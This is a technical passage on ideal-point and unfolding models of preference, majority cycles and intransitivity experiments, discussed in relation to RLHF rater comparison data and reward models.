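where h is an increasing function with h(0) = 1/2, such as the logistic curve σ. If A and B are equally far from the ideal point, the rater is equally likely to choose either. Measured in hundreds of words, the four responses above have lengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. For a rater whose ideal is 2, the squared distances are 2.25, 1, 0 and 4. With the logistic curve, this rater chooses B over A with probability σ(1.25), about 0.78, and C over D with probability σ(4), about 0.98. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which minus the squared distance is the rater's personal score for a response, so the choices of any one rater are still transitive.

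Raters may also care more about some features than others. A weighted model multiplies the squared gap on each dimension by a weight, then adds the results. Suppose two raters both want 200 words and a warmth of 3, and length is measured in units of 100 words. Response A has the right length but a warmth of 1, while B has the right warmth but is 100 words too long. With equal weights, A's squared distance is 4 and B's is 1, so the first rater prefers B. If the second rater gives length five times the weight of warmth, the distances become 4 and 5, and this rater prefers A. Carbonero and colleagues show that weighting the dimensions is equivalent to stretching the axes. If all raters have the same weights, the same stretch works for everyone, so the weighted model adds flexibility only when weights differ between raters.

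For some features raters have no best amount within reach. A vector model covers this case by giving each rater a direction in the space instead of a point, with responses further along that direction always better. It is the limit of the ideal-point model as the ideal point moves far away. Suppose a lies at distance t from the origin in the direction u, where u has length one. Multiplying out the squares gives

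d²(B, a) − d²(A, a) = |B|² − |A|² + 2t u·(A − B),

where |A| is A's distance from the origin and u·(A − B) is how much further A lies than B in the direction u. As t grows, the last term swamps the others. Dividing everything by 2t, so that choices don't become ever more certain, leaves only u·(A − B), a weighted sum of the differences in features.

The vector model permits fewer rankings. On a line it permits two, A B C D and D C B A. In a plane with four responses it permits at most 12 of the 18, those whose regions extend to infinity. The other six have enclosed regions, so only a rater with a nearby ideal point can produce them.

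### Estimating the positions

Coombs and his colleagues looked for positions that fit the order of every distance exactly. In one dimension a computer can do this quickly. In two or more, even deciding whether such positions exist is computationally very hard, and Busing knows of no case where the exact approach has worked on real data.

The practical alternative came from multidimensional scaling, which draws a map of items from judgements of how similar they are. Joseph Kruskal gave that method a measure of misfit called stress in 1964, and others soon applied it to unfolding. The data are a table with a row for each rater i, a column for each item j, and the rater's ranks in the cells. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions and a starting position for each ideal point and item, then computes the distance dᵢⱼ from each rater's ideal point to each item.

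Ranks are not distances, so the next step replaces them with numbers that can be compared with distances. For each rater, the program finds the values γᵢⱼ closest to the current distances that still respect the rater's order. Say a rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D, but their current distances are 1, 3, 2 and 4. B and C are the wrong way round. The closest values in the right order are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, where B and C meet at their average. Raw stress is the square root of the average, over all raters and items, of

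(γᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)².

Here the squared gaps are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The program holds the γ values fixed and moves the points to bring the distances closer to them, which pulls B towards the rater and pushes C away. It then recomputes the γ values from the new distances and moves the points again, repeating both steps until stress stops falling. Neither step can raise the stress if the program uses a suitable method, but the procedure may stop at an arrangement that no small change can improve, even though a larger change would. Researchers therefore choose the starting arrangement carefully or try several.

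### Degenerate solutions and their remedy

A serious flaw in this procedure is that it can fit any preferences perfectly with a map that contains no information about the raters. If the program places all the raters at one point and all the items at another, every distance is the same. Because the γ values may be tied, the program can set them all equal to that distance, which makes the stress zero whatever the raters said.

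Busing proves that such degenerate solutions arise exactly when the rules for choosing the γ values allow the program to add a constant to all of them. A large constant makes the differences between ranks negligible. Ordinary multidimensional scaling is less prone to this problem because its data include distances within a set of items, whereas unfolding has only distances between raters and items.

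Kruskal and Carroll tried to solve the problem in 1969 by dividing each rater's misfit by the variance of the distances, which is zero in a degenerate solution. This didn't work well because the misfit and the variance both shrink towards zero near a degenerate solution, and Jan de Leeuw proved in 1983 that their ratio can stay low as they do. Willem Heiser suspected that researchers had obtained the informative maps in print only because they had stopped their programs too early.

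The remedy that Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005) propose in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation* uses a different measure of spread. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 have the same variance as 101, 102, 103, 104, but their coefficients of variation are 0.45 and 0.01. The new loss function multiplies raw stress by a penalty that grows as this coefficient falls. At its default settings it is

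raw stress × average over raters of (1 + 0.5/vᵢ²),

where vᵢ is the coefficient of variation of rater i's γ values. A rater with values 1, 2, 3, 4 contributes 3.5 to the average. Adding 100 to each value raises the contribution to about 4,200, so the program no longer gains by adding a large constant.

Busing reports a simulation in which the rankings followed the distance model without error. Starting from random positions and using a separate transformation for each rater, the method recovered the correct arrangement in 98% of trials with the default settings. With a much stronger penalty, it recovered the arrangement in none of them, because the penalty forces the γ values towards equal steps. The simulation shows that the method can find an ideal-point structure when one exists, but not that people's preferences have one.

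The standard test on real data uses rankings of 15 breakfast items by 21 business students and their wives. An older program that divides by the variance gave 15 of these 42 people almost the same distance to every item but one. With the new penalty, the average correlation between each person's ranking and the fitted distances rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The map also made sense, with soft breads opposite hard ones and fattening items opposite plainer ones. Yet the older program had lower stress by its own measure, 0.40 against 0.56, so a low stress value alone is weak evidence that an unfolding has succeeded.

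The penalized version has since become a standard recommendation. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends it and applies unfolding to 288 ways of analysing a benchmark, which take the place of human raters. Each analysis produces a ranking of 13 statistical methods.

### What the data leave undetermined

Even a good solution is never unique, because shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole map, with raters and items moved together, leaves the order of all distances unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) notes this and reports no further theory for a finite set of rankings except work on degenerate solutions. The directions on the map therefore have no built-in meaning, and the researcher chooses labels such as "soft" and "fattening"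 by looking at where the items ended up.

Individual positions are also uncertain, because every ideal length from 150 to 225 words gives the ranking C B A D. A rater with this ranking could want 160 words or 220. Choice probabilities can narrow the range, because a rater whose ideal is near the midpoint between two responses chooses almost at random between them. But they don't determine the unit of distance. Doubling every distance quadruples the differences between squared distances, and making h a quarter as steep cancels the effect.

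Weights that differ between raters restrict rotation, because each weight belongs to a particular axis. This matters when the obvious axes are the wrong ones. Clyde Coombs and the demographer Lolagene Coombs studied preferences about family composition in many countries. Tversky reports that ideal points for the number of children and the balance between the sexes described these preferences better than ideal numbers of boys and girls. An unweighted map could not distinguish the two descriptions, because rotating the axes for boys and girls gives axes for their total and difference. Similarly, raters might have an ideal total length and an ideal share of explanation, rather than ideal amounts of explanation and of everything else.

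### Ratings and votes

Unfolding can also use answers to one item at a time. In surveys, people may disagree with a moderate statement for opposite reasons, some because it goes too far and others because it doesn't go far enough. The generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM), which Roberts and colleagues introduced in 2000, combines the two kinds of disagreement into one observed answer. Let δ be the person's position minus the statement's. In a simple version with two answers,

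P(agree) = (e^(δ+τ) + e^(2δ+τ)) / (1 + e^(δ+τ) + e^(2δ+τ) + e^(3δ)),

where τ sets how wide the range of agreement is. The four terms below the line stand for disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. With τ = 1, a person at the statement's own position agrees with probability 0.73, and a person two units away on either side agrees with probability 0.29.

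Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, criticize the GGUM for this symmetry because people at the two extremes may not object equally strongly. Their alternative gives each possible answer its own attraction points on the line. The strongest disagreement has one point, and every other answer has two, one on each side of that point. People choose the answer with the greatest appeal, which is minus the squared distance from their position to an attraction point, plus random noise. With two possible answers, moving one of the outer attraction points to infinity recovers the ordinary model, in which agreement only rises or only falls along the line.

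Lei and Rodriguez compared the models on a survey in which 2,621 Americans answered ten questions about immigration. One item proposed letting undocumented immigrants stay if they learned English and paid a fine. People on the right could object to letting them stay, and people on the left could object to the conditions. The ordinary model scored 77,064 on a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, compared with 69,431 for the GGUM and 68,591 for the new model; lower scores are better. The ordinary model also ordered people in a way that seemed unrelated to their party. The survey favoured unfolding, because its designers had written most of the questions to draw objections from both extremes. The GGUM also captured no more of the 45 correlations between answers than the ordinary model did; both captured 24, and the new model captured 29.

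Political scientists estimate legislators' ideal points from their votes. The best-known method is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Each vote offers two outcomes, passing the bill or keeping things as they are, and a legislator tends to vote for whichever is closer to their ideal point. *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020) applies a related probabilistic model to the US Senate without specifying in advance what the dimensions are. Most of the ideal points fall near a single line that runs from the most liberal senators to the most conservative.

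A vote resembles a comparison between two responses, and it shows how little one pair reveals. In one dimension, the difference between squared distances in the choice rule simplifies to

2(A − B)(a − m), where m = (A + B)/2.

The probability of choosing the longer response thus rises steadily with the rater's ideal length, and equals one half when the ideal is at the midpoint. Responses of 100 and 300 words have the same midpoint as responses of 150 and 250. If h is half as steep for the first pair, both pairs give the same probabilities for every rater. So locating the responses requires comparing each with several others, or inferring its position from the text, as neural versions of the model do. In legislative data, hundreds of members vote on the same pair, whereas the RLHF datasets described earlier are sparse.

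### When a best amount is plausible

Psychometricians choose between an unfolding model and a vector model, in which more is always better, depending on the attribute. On an ability test, the chance of a correct answer keeps rising with ability, so unfolding would serve no purpose. Tversky gives the examples of money, which everyone wants more of, and temperature, which people like best at an intermediate level that varies from person to person. By the same reasoning, accuracy in a response calls for a vector model, while length and warmth call for an ideal point. A grieving user may want more warmth than one debugging code, but either can find a response too warm.

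Coombs also offered a reason why a best amount exists. Most choices mix something good with something bad, and he proposed that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". Suppose that a response of x hundred words gives a reader information worth 6√x but takes effort worth x²/2 to read. The first few sentences help most, and each further paragraph is more tiring than the last. The net value peaks at about 208 words. The four responses in the example have net values of 4.1, 5.5, 6.5 and 4.0, which gives the ranking C B A D, the same as for an ideal length of 200 words. An ideal-point model can therefore describe a reader's choices even if the reader never thinks of an ideal length.

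Preferences over one set of responses may still not show which model is right. A rater whose ideal length is 500 words and a rater who wants as many words as possible both rank the four responses D C B A. Only a response well over 500 words could distinguish them. If a language model seldom writes such responses, its comparison data will make it look as if more length is always better, as more accuracy is. A reward model trained on that data can then push the language model past the length that raters like.

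## What ideal-point models can and cannot represent

A model with a single ideal point can represent a rater who likes a moderate amount best, but not one who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles appear only when a model combines several ideal points, and even then their strength is limited.

### One rater with one ideal point

For one prompt and one rater, an ideal-point model gives each response A the score r(A) = −d²(A, a), where d(A, a) is the distance from A to the rater's ideal point a. The rater prefers A to B exactly when r(A) > r(B), so the preferences are transitive, as they are under any rule that scores each response separately.

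The proof works for any number of dimensions and any weighting of them. It requires only that the distance from A to the ideal point stays the same whichever response A is compared with.

The ideal point may also vary with the prompt. A rater might want 50 words on a capital city and 800 on the causes of a war. Each prompt then has its own set of scores, as in any scalar reward model, and the proof applies to each prompt separately.

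### Squared distance as a weighted sum

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−|A − a|² = 2a·A − |A|² − |a|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The first term is a vector model in which the rater's weights are 2a. The middle term, −|A|², depends on the response but not on the rater, so it acts like a measure of quality that all raters share. This quality is partly conventional, because moving the origin of the space shifts some of it into the raters' weights. Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, write the same score divided by two.

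If a rater's ideal length is 200 words, a response of L hundred words scores 4L − L². A vector model can match this score exactly if its features include both L and L². A neural network that learns its features from text can learn to compute L².

The equivalence also runs the other way. Suppose a vector model gives response A the score w·A + q(A), where the weights w differ between raters and the quality q does not. An ideal-point model can reproduce these scores by setting each ideal point to w/2 and adding one coordinate, h(A), on which every rater's ideal is zero. The extra coordinate has to satisfy

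h(A)² = K − |A|² − q(A),

where K is a constant large enough to keep the right side from going negative. For any finite set of responses, such a constant exists.

If the space is learned, an ideal-point model and a vector model with a shared quality term can represent the same choices, though one may need an extra dimension. If one predicts better, its form may simply be easier to learn, so the result would be weak evidence about whether raters have ideal points. The two models become identical if the network scales every response's features to length one, because |A|² is then constant. The form matters more when a researcher fixes the features in advance, or when the model has to score responses longer than any in its data.

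### How several ideal points produce a cycle

Ideal points add something new when raters differ. Place three responses at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (2, 3), where the coordinates might stand for length and warmth in suitable units. Three raters then have these squared distances:

| Rater | Ideal point | To A | To B | To C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 10 | A B C |
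| 2 | (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 5 | B C A |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 5 | 13 | 2 | C A B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although each rater's own preferences are consistent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes would give all three responses the same score.

Averaging the raters' personal scores instead puts C first, with a mean squared distance of 5.7, compared with 8.7 for both A and B. The average of several squared distances equals the squared distance from the mean ideal point plus a constant, so averaged scores rank items as a single rater at that mean point would, and they cannot cycle. The cycle comes from counting votes, because a vote does not record how strongly each rater feels.

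Random error can also remove the cycle. If each rater's log odds equal the difference in squared distances, A still beats B 67% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. But raters now choose B over C only 49% of the time, because the two who favour B prefer it only slightly and often choose C by mistake. Doubling the log odds raises this to 59% and restores the cycle. So whether a population of ideal points produces a cycle depends on how reliably raters act on small differences.

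### One dimension and more than one

Such a cycle cannot occur when the responses and ideal points lie on a line. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences are transitive whenever voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite position on a shared line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

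Suppose, for contradiction, that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More than half of the raters prefer C to A and more than half prefer A to B, so at least one rater holds both preferences and ranks B last. By the same argument, at least one rater ranks A last and at least one ranks C last. But when the responses lie on a line, no rater ranks the middle one last, so a cycle of three is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

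In a plane, this protection disappears, because any of three responses can come last unless they lie on one line. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in this setting, when voters prefer points closer to their ideal points, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless some point is a median in every direction. A point is such a median if every line through it has at least half of the ideal points on each side, counting those on the line.

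The three raters above have no such point, and three votes are enough to make all of them worse off:

| Response | Squared distance for rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 2 | |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 13.25 | 1.25 | raters 1 and 3 |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | raters 2 and 3 |
| (3, −1) | 5 | 10 | 13 | raters 1 and 2 |

A developer who kept replacing a response with one that most raters preferred could in principle follow this path. McKelvey's theorem shows that such paths exist, but it doesn't show that training would follow one.

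Majority preferences can be free of cycles even when ideal points have more than one dimension. If the ideal points are symmetric about a centre, then for any two options, most raters are on the same side of the dividing line as the centre. The majority therefore agrees with a rater at the centre on every pair, so its preferences are transitive, and cycles can arise only if the ideal points are asymmetric.

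Adding features to a scalar reward model has a related drawback, because it can expose cycles in raters' preferences that no score can fit. A model that uses only length gives two equally long responses the same score, which can hide a cycle by merging responses that raters tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* proves that richer features reduce the loss from merging but can expose more of these cycles. In its experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions.

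### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* describes this as a result about a growing number of raters, but three raters are enough for it to hold.

Suppose three raters each rank the responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three responses, the majority preference forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible outcomes, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 300 responses, it exceeds 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

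Adding raters raises the probability of a cycle much less than adding responses does. With three responses and all rankings equally likely, the probability rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% as the number of raters grows without limit.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where some rankings are more likely than others. Each rater builds a ranking from the top, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The result still holds if the weights stay within fixed bounds, which prevent any response from being overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

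Both versions give every ranking some chance of occurring, but an ideal-point model with few dimensions rules out most rankings of a long list. The theorem therefore does not cover raters who judge many responses by only two or three features.

One response can beat all the others even when some of the others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. In their model, however, such winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the chance that one exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses.

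### A ceiling on cycles from consistent raters

Ideal points can produce cycles only up to a certain strength. In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true. Averaging over raters gives

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2,

where P(A, B) is the proportion of choices that favour A over B. Because P(C, A) = 1 − P(A, C), this is the same as

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

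The second form is the triangle inequality. It holds for every mixture of transitive raters, whatever their ideal points and however many dimensions the space has. It also holds for raters whose random errors follow Bradley-Terry, because adding suitable random noise to each response's score and then ranking the responses gives the same choice probabilities.

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Cycle |
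|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.58 | no |
| Xing's uneven attention | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.88 | no |
| Tversky's model with square roots | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.93 | yes |
| The three raters above | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | yes |
| A stronger cycle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 | yes |
| Two near-certain choices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.47 | no |

In a cycle of three responses, majorities of two thirds each are the limit of what a population of consistent raters can produce. If every majority were 70%, no such population could have produced the choices, and they would need a different kind of model. Longer cycles allow larger majorities. In a cycle of four responses, the majority shares can sum to 3, so all four can be 75%.

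The last row, adapted from an example by Carroll and De Soete, breaks the triangle inequality without forming a cycle, since A beats C 51% of the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. It also states that, for up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every three options can come from a mixture of rankings.

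Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that raters are consistent. The square-root rater has a real within-rater cycle, yet a group of consistent raters could produce the same probabilities. If three responses do not lie on a line, ideal points in a plane can produce all six rankings of them, so an ideal-point population could also reproduce the effect of uneven attention in Xing's example. The inequality is more useful when it fails. Psychologists have tested it on repeated choices by individual people.

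### Ideal points that wander

A rater's own ideal may vary from one comparison to the next. In the model that De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo (1986), in *The wandering ideal point model*, proposed, the rater draws a new ideal point for each comparison from a Gaussian cloud and picks the closer response. If m is the centre of a circular cloud, and distances are measured in standard deviations of the cloud, then

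P(A over B) = Φ((d²(B, m) − d²(A, m)) / (2d(A, B))),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. The new element is the division by d(A, B), the distance between the two responses. The same advantage in score makes a choice more certain when the responses are alike, so the comparison context matters.

Suppose a rater's ideal level of formality varies around zero. Response B is at 2, C is at −2, and A is a slightly less formal version of B at 1.8. The rater picks A over B 97% of the time, because A is closer to almost any ideal the rater might have. B and C are equally good on average, so the rater picks each half the time. But the rater picks A over C only 54% of the time, because making B slightly less formal barely changes how it compares with a very different style. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the rater to pick A over C at least 97% of the time, and giving each response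 a single score cannot fit these probabilities.

The model does satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A beats C with at least the smaller of those two probabilities. A rater whose ideal point varies can still make three choices that form a cycle, but the more probable choices cannot form one. This is because the Gaussian distribution of ideal points is symmetric, so the rater picks the option closer to its centre more than half the time.

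A lopsided distribution of ideal points can produce a within-rater cycle. For example, a rater whose ideal point is equally likely to be (1, 0), (4, 2) or (1, 2) at each comparison prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. The ceiling still applies because every momentary ideal point gives a complete ranking, and the chance of drawing it does not depend on which pair is shown.

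Carroll and De Soete fitted the Gaussian version to choices by 234 undergraduates about which of nine celebrities they would rather interview. A two-dimensional model with a randomly varying ideal point fitted better than a vector model with randomly varying weights, and a single scale fitted poorly. The resulting map separated politicians from entertainers and film stars from athletes, although the model used only the proportion of students who chose one celebrity over another. But the analysis treated the students as repetitions of one person, and the fit could equally describe 234 people with different fixed ideals.

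### Weights that depend on the pair

To breach the ceiling, the rule for judging a response has to change with the response beside it. One way is to let the weight of each criterion depend on the pair. The rater then prefers A to B if

w₁(A, B)·[(B₁ − a₁)² − (A₁ − a₁)²] + … + wₙ(A, B)·[(Bₙ − aₙ)² − (Aₙ − aₙ)²] > 0,

where A₁ is the position of A on the first criterion and w₁(A, B) is the weight that criterion receives when the rater compares A with B.

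Suppose the squared gaps from the ideal on three criteria are 1, 2 and 3 for response A, 2, 3 and 1 for B, and 3, 1 and 2 for C. With equal weights, the three responses tie. But if the rater ignores whichever criterion separates the two responses most, perhaps because the difference looks like a mistake, A is better than B by 1 on each of the remaining criteria, for a total lead of 2. Likewise, B leads C by 2 and C leads A by 2. If these leads are log odds, the rater chooses the leading response in each pair with probability 0.88, and the three probabilities around the loop sum to 2.64.

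If the weights can take any value for each pair, the model can fit any choices but predicts nothing about new ones. To predict them, it needs a rule that determines the weights from the responses, which a pair-scoring model also has to learn.

### What anonymous choices leave hidden

Most RLHF datasets do not record which rater made each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that these datasets therefore cannot distinguish between different reasons for an even split between responses A and B. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or all may think the two are equal and pick one because the interface requires it. A developer would want to respond differently in each case.

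Asking each rater the same question twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement. If 70% of choices favour A, two different raters will disagree 42% of the time. If every rater has the same 70% chance of picking A, raters will also contradict their own earlier choices 42% of the time. If instead 70% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, no rater will contradict an earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the rate at which raters disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves measures the lasting disagreement. Hidden ties require letting raters decline to choose.

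Their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable preferences. Carroll and De Soete doubt this for memorable items, since people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Memory would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

If raters always pick the response closer to their ideal length, the proportion choosing the shorter of two responses is the proportion whose ideal lies below the midpoint of the two lengths. Anonymous choices on enough pairs with different midpoints would therefore reveal the whole distribution of ideal lengths. But this distribution would be over choices rather than raters, so it would be the same whether one rater's ideal varied or many raters had different fixed ideals.

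Comparisons reveal less about how raters differ under a vector model, because raters with opposite preferences cancel out. Suppose half of the raters want as much formality as possible and half want as little. Every pair then splits them evenly, and the same would happen if they were divided over warmth. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, use a case like this to prove that one comparison per rater cannot reveal how widely raters differ. Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences, because they show which preferences go together. One is enough if raters also report whether their preference is strong, since in this example strong preferences would appear only for pairs that differ in formality. These results assume that the features are known and that the developer can produce pairs that differ in any direction.

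Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater does reveal the average rater if every rater's weights have the same overall size, so that nobody cares more than anyone else. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example without that assumption. Every rater scores one response 0.5. Ninety percent score the other response 1, while the rest find it offensive and score it −10. Under the logistic curve, the offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, though its average score is lower. It would also win 56% if every rater mildly preferred it.

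Another remedy is to show three responses at once. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half of them may rank the responses A B C and half C B A, or all six rankings may be equally common. Asking raters for the best of the three distinguishes these cases, because B would never win in the first and would win a third of the time in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, when scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution across raters, best-of-three choices can determine how the scores of different responses are correlated, while pairwise choices cannot.

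Recording who made each choice also helps in estimating a distance measure that all users share. *One for All* (2022) studies when comparisons labelled by user determine both this measure and each user's ideal point. In k dimensions, the measure has k(k + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each user's ideal point adds k more, so the comparisons needed to estimate the measure can be spread across many users. Each of OpenAI's rankings of four to nine responses already contains several choices by one person, but splitting the rankings into anonymous pairs discards that link.

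## Experiments on whether one person's choices form cycles

A single circular triple proves little, so researchers looking for within-rater cycles ask the same person about each pair many times. Most of these experiments use gambles because researchers can set the prizes and probabilities exactly.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles to test the threshold rule described earlier, in which a person ignores small differences on the most important criterion.

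| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so similar chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two chances were close, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

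Eighteen Harvard students first chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Eight showed the expected pattern, and Tversky invited only them to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten comparisons 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that earlier answers would be harder to remember. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. When Tversky later explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

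Because Tversky selected the participants, the experiment can't show how common cycles are. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with these five gambles, but only six did when the gaps between the chances of winning were twice as large.

A second experiment was closer to comparing AI responses. Students chose between college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. From 36 students, Tversky picked 15 whose answers fitted the threshold rule and built new profiles around their apparent thresholds. About 31% of the triples violated weak stochastic transitivity, compared with the 20% expected by chance if the underlying preferences were transitive. On seeing the results, one student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

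### Switching between transitive orders

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a person can produce such results without having a circular preference. They describe an academic who always holds meetings at the place closest to where she has just taught. She teaches near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over a term, she two thirds of the time picks the alumni centre over the library, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often. In effect, her ideal point moves, but on any given day she ranks the three places consistently.

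For someone who switches at random like this, the triangle inequality caps the sum of the three shares around a cycle at 2. Tversky's participant above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone who switches between orders would deviate at least this far by chance about a third of the time. Six of the eight participants broke the inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

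Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set in which every gamble had the same average winnings, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student compared every pair in each set 20 times. One student broke the triangle inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. Two significant results in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce. The test had reasonable power, detecting 77% of simulated violations drawn at random, though it would miss mild ones more often.

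The number of Tversky's eight participants found to violate weak stochastic transitivity depends on the statistical method. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test in 1985, and their corrected version rejected it for only one. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that more accurate methods raise the number to three. They also fitted versions of the threshold rule and the additive-difference model to Tversky's data and four replications. For two thirds of the people these models made predictions about, the best-fitting model violates weak stochastic transitivity. But a good fit to choice proportions doesn't rule out switching, which can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

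In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) pooled the data from Tversky's eight participants and the 18 in the replication. They found four people who violated weak stochastic transitivity but whose choices were consistent with switching between preferences. They question whether such a person is rational, and compare them to a politician who tosses a coin to choose between opposite positions on the same issue. Rational or not, these people made majority choices that a model with several ideal points could reproduce but a single set of scores could not.

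The triangle test also assumes that each choice is an independent random draw. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with a different approach. If a person keeps one order for a while and then changes to another, answers close together in time will agree more often than independent draws would.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier experiments had found few cycles because they used the wrong gambles. They built new ones from a mathematical paradox. In one set of three, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

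| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If the lotteries are drawn independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

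At the University of Warwick, 100 students made choices within 11 such sets, including one control, and repeated every choice after a break. Each student then played one of their choices for real money. In the set above, 59% of students chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second, but most of these cycles ran opposite to the predicted direction, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Across the ten sets other than the control, 26.5% of the triples were cycles, and reversed cycles outnumbered predicted ones by 19 to 7. The additive-difference model can produce cycles in either direction.

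The 26.5% cycle rate may be weak evidence on its own, since someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the repetitions are more informative. Students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those (32%) were cycles. If random error had caused the cycles, they should have been less common among repeated answers. The 51 most consistent students also produced more cycles than the other 49, with an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6.

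Even repeated cycles can be accidental, though. A person who is certain about two of the pairs and undecided about the third will choose in a cycle half the time and repeat the same cycle a quarter of the time. In the set above, 26 of the 100 students repeated the same cycle. To tell how many really had circular preferences, a researcher needs to know how often people make errors on each pair.

### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

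*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) estimates those error rates by asking each question twice within a short session. The true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences may change between sessions but not during one, so if the person answers the same question differently within a session, at least one of the answers must be an error.

Let p be the proportion of sessions in which the person truly prefers X to Y, and e the probability of an error on that pair. Errors are independent of one another. Then

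P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e).

The second formula doesn't contain p, so the rate of contradictions within sessions reveals the error rate. The remaining variation comes from changes in preference. For example, three people could each choose X 70% of the time for different reasons:

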